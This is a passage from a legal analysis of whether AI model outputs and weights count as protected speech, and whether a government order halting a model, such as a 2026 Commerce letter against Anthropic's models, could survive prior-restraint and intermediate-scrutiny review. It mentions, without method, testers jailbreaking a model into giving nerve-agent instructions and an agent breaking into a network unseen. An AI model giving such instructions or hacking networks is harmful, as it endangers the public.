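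*Lamont* is also a problem for Salib's argument, because the reader won even though the sender was a foreign government. Salib interprets it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The Court did worry that people would be afraid to ask for propaganda, but it based its decision on the addressee's rights. Readers of AI outputs therefore probably have a stronger claim than Salib allows, though *Mandel* makes it hard to say how much stronger.

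### Certainty and intent

In the *Stanford Law Review* in 2025, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argued against protection by proposing a "speech certainty" test, under which something is a person's speech only if that person knew what they were saying when they said it. A programmer can work out what ordinary code will display, but the developer of a machine-learning system can't do the same for its output, so Austin and Levy conclude that the output isn't the developer's speech. The test gives judges a fairly clear line, but it does little to answer a reader whose claim to protection doesn't depend on the developer being the speaker.

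David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that speech requires an intention to communicate, which models lack, and that users therefore have no free-speech right to receive a model's output. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing outputs to a tree falling in a forest, whose crash isn't speech just because somebody hears it. Yet the paper also calls listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting outputs. The tree is also a poor comparison for most answers. A reader can check a chatbot's explanation of a tax law, disagree with it and repeat it to a friend, which is much of what the listener cases protect.

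The comparison works better when nobody reads the output. Models increasingly act as agents that send commands to other software, and an agent might break into a network without showing its user any text. In *Corley*, the DVD case, the appeals court protected code for the information it conveys to people, but not for what it makes a computer do. A listener's right seems not to cover an agent's commands, because no person receives them. A government worried about hacking would therefore have a stronger argument if it focused on the model's actions rather than its explanations.

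*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, is the fullest recent reply to these sceptics. Barthold thinks a model's output counts as speech if it is expressive and a person made a choice somewhere in the process that produced it. Otherwise, he argues, judges would have to reconsider the status of photographs, because the camera does most of the work of making them, and of libraries, because no librarian knows every view on the shelves. The camera is the better example, since every book in the library had an author who knew what it said.

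Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to argue that the government may not cut off information at its source. A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers liable for obscene books they didn't know they had. The Supreme Court struck it down because booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold argues that pressure on an AI company harms its readers in the same way.

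He also revives the company's own claim, relying on *Moody*, the social media case, to argue that choosing training data and setting a model's guardrails are editorial decisions. One of his examples of guardrails is the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how its model Claude should behave and which the company uses in training. Volokh and colleagues had already pointed to an earlier version of this training technique, and thought that a model carefully tuned to reflect its makers' views might be a conduit for their ideas.

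Anthropic's constitution supports a speech claim better than a weights file does, because people wrote it and it states their views on ethics. If the government halted Claude until Anthropic changed those views, the company would have a strong claim. Lutnick's remark about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests would support that claim if he meant something like this. But the constitution is a much weaker basis for treating a particular answer as Anthropic's speech. Salib would say that the company had only raised the model well, as a parent raises a child. An order based on the model's skill at finding software flaws would leave Anthropic free to publish the constitution and to train other models on it.

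### What the courts have said

*A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) describes scholars as still divided on this question in April 2026. Courts have said little about it. The main ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had been talking to chatbots that played fictional characters on the company's app. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' words.

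In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead, but she agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had earlier let a beer seller challenge a law against selling beer to young men, and she thought an AI company restricted in what it could offer was in a similar position. This part of the ruling would help a developer fighting a halt order, because the developer could bring its users' claim without proving that the outputs were its own speech.

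But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the outputs were speech. She thought the company had compared its chatbots to video game characters without adequately explaining what made a language model's words expressive. She drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about decisions that a company leaves to an AI tool. Barthold complains that Barrett only raised questions, and that Conway and the judges in two 2025 cases about social media feeds wrote as if she had answered them.

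Conway refused to end the case early on the ground that chatbot output is protected speech. She did not hold that the output falls outside the First Amendment, and the company could have raised the argument again with better evidence. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, still called the ruling dangerous. It warned that early decisions about new media can become defaults for decades, and criticised Conway for starting from the assumption that the words weren't expressive. EFF argued that a chatbot's answers often reflect its users' expression too, since users write the instructions. Conway declined to allow an immediate appeal on the question, and the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

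Unlike the court in *Garcia*, a Georgia state court suggested that a chatbot's outputs could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* No ruling from 2026 appears to have settled the matter. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that free speech is no defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

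These suits are an imperfect guide to halt orders because they concern whether a company should pay for harm that certain conversations allegedly caused. A halt order stops everyone's conversations, including those no one has complained about.

### A political question and a request for a weapon

Suppose testers get a hosted model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the government orders its developer to shut the model down. The order would keep the model from giving those instructions to a customer, but it would also keep it from giving a campaign volunteer the best arguments against the President's trade policy.

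The second customer has no realistic claim. Even if the recipe is speech, a ban limited to such recipes has a fair chance of passing strict scrutiny. The volunteer has a much stronger claim. Volokh and colleagues would give her a right to read the answer and to use the model to write her leaflets. Salib would give her a weaker interest in listening, which the fear of chemical weapons would outweigh unless that fear was a pretext. The government can also argue that it did not object to her question and blocked the answer only because it came from the same model as the recipe.

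A user who claimed a right to receive the model's outputs would first have to show that she was entitled to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court said that people who claim a right to listen need a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A subscriber who already used the model for campaign work could probably show one, if a court was willing to treat a model as a speaker for this purpose, but someone who merely might have tried the model could not.

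The developer is the more natural plaintiff. It has the most money at stake and the best evidence about what the model can do, and under Conway's reasoning it could assert the volunteer's rights. But it may prefer not to fight its regulator, as Anthropic's conduct in June suggests. If it doesn't sue, business customers like Legion could, saying they had lost a source of information and a tool for writing.

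The volunteer can still put her question to several other companies' models. This helps the government a good deal under intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether people have other ways to communicate. It helps much less under strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court said in *Schneider v. State* (1939) that the government can't excuse closing one suitable place for speech by pointing to another. In *Mandel*, the academics could have read Mandel's books or heard him by telephone, but the Court would not say that these alternatives eliminated their interest in meeting him. However, they wanted his ideas in particular, while the volunteer probably just wants good arguments. A company that had built its software around the halted model would lose more than she would.

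The government's case can also be weaker if other models give out the same weapon recipe, because halting one of them then protects nobody and a court might suspect another motive. Anthropic made a similar point in June, when it pointed out that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government's case is strongest if only the halted model can help with the weapon but many others can discuss trade policy.

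## Would a halt order be a prior restraint, and could it survive?

If a court accepts that a model's weights or answers are speech, a halt order is vulnerable because it stops that speech before anyone can receive it. Courts' hostility to such bans draws on the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who described press freedom as the right to publish without permission, with any consequences coming afterwards.

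A prior restraint can be a direct ban, such as a court order against printing a particular article. It can also be a licence requirement, under which nobody may publish until an official agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, by Alex Mark and his supervisor Aaron Scher, treats bans on publishing classified AI research as direct bans. It treats limits on releasing weights or offering access to a hosted model as licence requirements, because a developer who passes the required tests may go ahead. It warns that an outright prohibition on either would come closer to a direct ban. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 was a licence requirement in form, but it shut both models down for everyone.

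### Direct bans

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis had accused the police chief of graft and links with gangsters, and a judge had permanently forbidden its publisher to produce another paper like it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed prior restraints in a few exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from revealing when troopships will sail in wartime. The ban came after nine issues had appeared, so *Near* would also help a developer ordered to withdraw a model that was already in use.

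Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in *New York Times v. United States* (1971), but said only that prior restraints face a "heavy presumption" against them and that the government had not overcome it. The standard therefore comes from the justices' separate opinions, several of which appear in Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea, and would not have allowed even a temporary order without it. Justice Byron White expected publication to do substantial damage but voted for the newspapers,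 partly because Congress hadn't authorised such bans.

The one modern injunction against publishing technical information on national security grounds came in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, fearing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions to protect nuclear weapons data, so the judge had the authority from Congress that Justice White had found missing in the Pentagon Papers case. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published its article, and no higher court reviewed the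 injunction.

A halt order could be more effective than that injunction, because other people could work out the bomb's design, but only the developer has the weights, at least until a rival trains an equally capable model. Stewart's standard would still be hard to meet. Damage from published weights might well be irreparable, but it depends on somebody later choosing to misuse them. Tests can show that a model can break into a network without showing that its release will lead directly and immediately to a disaster. Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing AI research would survive only with hard evidence of the danger.

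A developer with a good case might still have to wait years to publish. In 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a company that posted gun files online, to take them down until it had government approval. The company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction to let it post files during the lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that the company would lose its rights only temporarily if it eventually won, but files posted in the meantime would stay online forever. Judge Edith Jones dissented, pointing out that copies were already widely available and that even a short loss of free speech counts as irreparable harm.

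The majority's reasoning applies naturally to weights but is less convincing for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off if the government wins. The government would have to argue that users could do lasting damage before then.

### Licences and the Freedman safeguards

The procedural rules for licensing speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law gave exhibitors too little protection against a censor's mistakes. It required three safeguards:

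1. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period.
2. A court must then decide promptly whether the restriction can continue.
3. The censor, not the speaker, must start the court case and prove that the law permits the restriction.

The Court also requires clear standards. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), it struck down an ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks simply by saying they weren't in the public interest.

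A licensing scheme with good procedures can still be unlawful. Justice Brennan, who wrote *Freedman*, said in the Pentagon Papers case that *Freedman* was "not on point" for the press because it concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. If a model's outputs are fully protected speech, the government would also have to justify its refusal to license them.

However, the safeguards might not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system for large park events did not need the *Freedman* safeguards because officials did not base their decisions on what anyone planned to say. Mark and Scher think that safety tests could be treated similarly if testers look for dangerous behaviour rather than disfavoured ideas. But they accept that testers often have to read a model's text to find the danger, so a court might well decide that the tests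 were based on content.

In that case, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help it. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. But the Court stressed that the law covered only speech coordinated with those groups and left people free to speak independently. A developer who publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist group, so the decision supports the government only weakly.

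### If the order targets function

A court might instead decide that the order targets what a model does. The government could then cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The First Amendment did not apply because the prostitution had nothing to do with the books. A model's hacking ability is harder to separate from its speech, because the model uses text both to explain software and to attack it. A court would therefore probably apply at least intermediate scrutiny.

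*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent guide to how courts would review a halt order. Congress had passed a law barring American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

The first requirement of the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, is that the government have the constitutional power to act. This is easy to meet because Congress can regulate foreign trade, although the Commerce Department still needs authority from a statute.

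The government must then have a substantial interest. Preventing cyberattacks easily qualifies. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein note in their 2024 Lawfare article that the Court has accepted much less serious interests, including preventing petty crime. The harm must also be real rather than conjectural. In *TikTok*, the justices deferred heavily to the government's prediction that China could use the app to collect data on Americans. A court might also accept a prediction about what hackers would do with a model, if the government explained the basis for it.

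The interest must also be unrelated to suppressing expression. The Court treated the TikTok law as content-neutral because collecting data has nothing to do with what people post. The government had also worried that China would manipulate what users saw, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. A halt order meant to prevent hacking could pass this part of the test, but one meant to change the political slant of a model's output could not. If an official gave both reasons, the parties could argue over which one mattered.

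Finally, the order must not burden much more speech than necessary. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on sharing data, but the Court allowed the government to choose a stronger one. The law also let the app stay in the country if it changed owners. A halt order that ended once the developer fixed a specific fault would have a similar advantage.

The Lawfare article would allow even an indefinite halt if a developer could not stop its model from designing a biological weapon. It compares such a rule to a fire ban during a dry year, which is lawful even though it keeps protesters from burning effigies. But a fire ban leaves protesters other ways to make their point, and it ends when the danger passes. The comparison works best for an order that also has a clear condition for ending.

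*TikTok* is less helpful to an official acting alone. In that case, Congress had debated the danger and passed a statute, and the government had negotiated with the company for years. The Court relied on public evidence and described its decision as narrow. A court would have much less cause to defer to a letter that gives no reasons.

### The June letter under both tests

Lutnick's letter would almost certainly have failed the tests for prior restraints. The military-intelligence regulation he cited sets a more specific standard than the one Judge Fletcher rejected in *Bernstein*, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. He also gave no reasons, so nobody could check whether he had followed the standard.

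The restrictions lasted 18 days, but Lutnick decided when to end them. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, the export regulations would have allowed up to 90 days for a decision or a referral to the President. Fletcher had criticised much the same timetable in 1999.

Export law also exempts Commerce's decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). This would have seriously obstructed part of Legion's lawsuit. It would not have stopped a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be explicit to keep constitutional claims out of court. A challenger could probably also argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But the challenger would have to sue, whereas *Freedman* requires the censor to do so. Jones wrote in her dissent in the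 gun-file case that a similar exclusion in arms-export law "alone should be fatal" to the government's licensing scheme.

The government would have had a better chance under intermediate scrutiny. It could have presented evidence about the jailbreak in court, and judges might have deferred to its view of the danger. But the evidence would have had to show more than the minor, already known flaws that Anthropic described.

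The order's breadth would have been the harder problem. It covered harmless questions as well as requests for help with hacking, and it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as foreign spies. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which concerned protest-free zones around abortion clinics, the Supreme Court said that the government must show it seriously tried less restrictive measures. Lutnick later adopted one when he restored Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The government could reply that it first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak and the company refused, but Anthropic disputed this too. On the public evidence, the letter would probably have failed intermediate scrutiny as written. An order that gave reasons and lasted only until Anthropic blocked a proven attack method would have had a good chance of surviving.

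### Safeguards written into a statute

Congress could fix many of these problems with a better procedure. The *Freedman* safeguards are a starting point for the First Amendment protections that Vagle wants in any licensing system for weights. They would slow regulators down and require them to prepare evidence, but would also protect the system if a court later held that weights were speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

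Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof on the government, as *Freedman* requires, and would come close to Justice Stewart's standard in the Pentagon Papers case. The bill would therefore be much easier to defend in court than the June letter.

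But the word "imminent" could make the power nearly useless against open weights. A model might make it much easier to build a biological weapon even if nobody is planning to build one yet. By the time an attack is imminent, thousands of people may have copies of the weights. Congress could instead let officials delay a release for a few days while a judge considers evidence of serious harm. *Freedman* allows a brief delay of this kind, but Brennan's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case would forbid it if the weights were fully protected speech.

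The Trump administration's system offers developers much less certainty. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that officials had not published the system's framework by mid-October, leaving it unclear which models it covers. If officials blocked a release under an unpublished standard, a court would have trouble finding the clear limits on discretion that licensing cases require.

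### Punishing a company for its own statements

Even if models are not speech, the government can't halt a model's release to punish its developer for criticising officials. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the developer must show that its protected speech was a motivating factor in the government's decision. The government can still win by proving it would have made the same decision without that speech.

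*Anthropic v. Department of War* tested this rule in a dispute about government purchasing, not the release of a model. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Anthropic sued in California, and Judge Rita Lin preliminarily enjoined the designation on 26 March 2026. As quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found that, according to the Pentagon's own records, it made the designation because of the company's "hostile manner through the press". She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

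In late August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. According to Law&Crime, she wrote that invoking national security without substance was "not a blank check" to punish critics. She reasoned in part that the Pentagon hadn't acted as if it feared sabotage. Days before acting against Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept seeking a contract with it afterwards. But as Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech.

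Anthropic lost a parallel case about a designation under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's decision, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The panel attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). By mid-October, Anthropic had asked the court to reconsider, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

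The panel's reasoning would help the government less in a case about a halt order. A customer can refuse to buy a product because it dislikes the seller's terms, but that doesn't give the government a reason to stop everyone else from using the product. Commerce would need another reason, such as a dangerous jailbreak. If Commerce could prove that it would have halted any company's model for the same reason, a retaliation claim would fail even if officials also disliked the company.

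Officials can also pressure a developer without issuing an order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it over its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can try to persuade private companies, but can't use threats against them to punish or suppress speech. Asking a developer to delay a model would therefore normally be lawful. Threatening it with an export order unless it changed the model's political answers would probably violate the First Amendment if those answers were protected speech. If the threat concerned only the model's hacking ability, the developer would first have to show that the government was suppressing speech at all.
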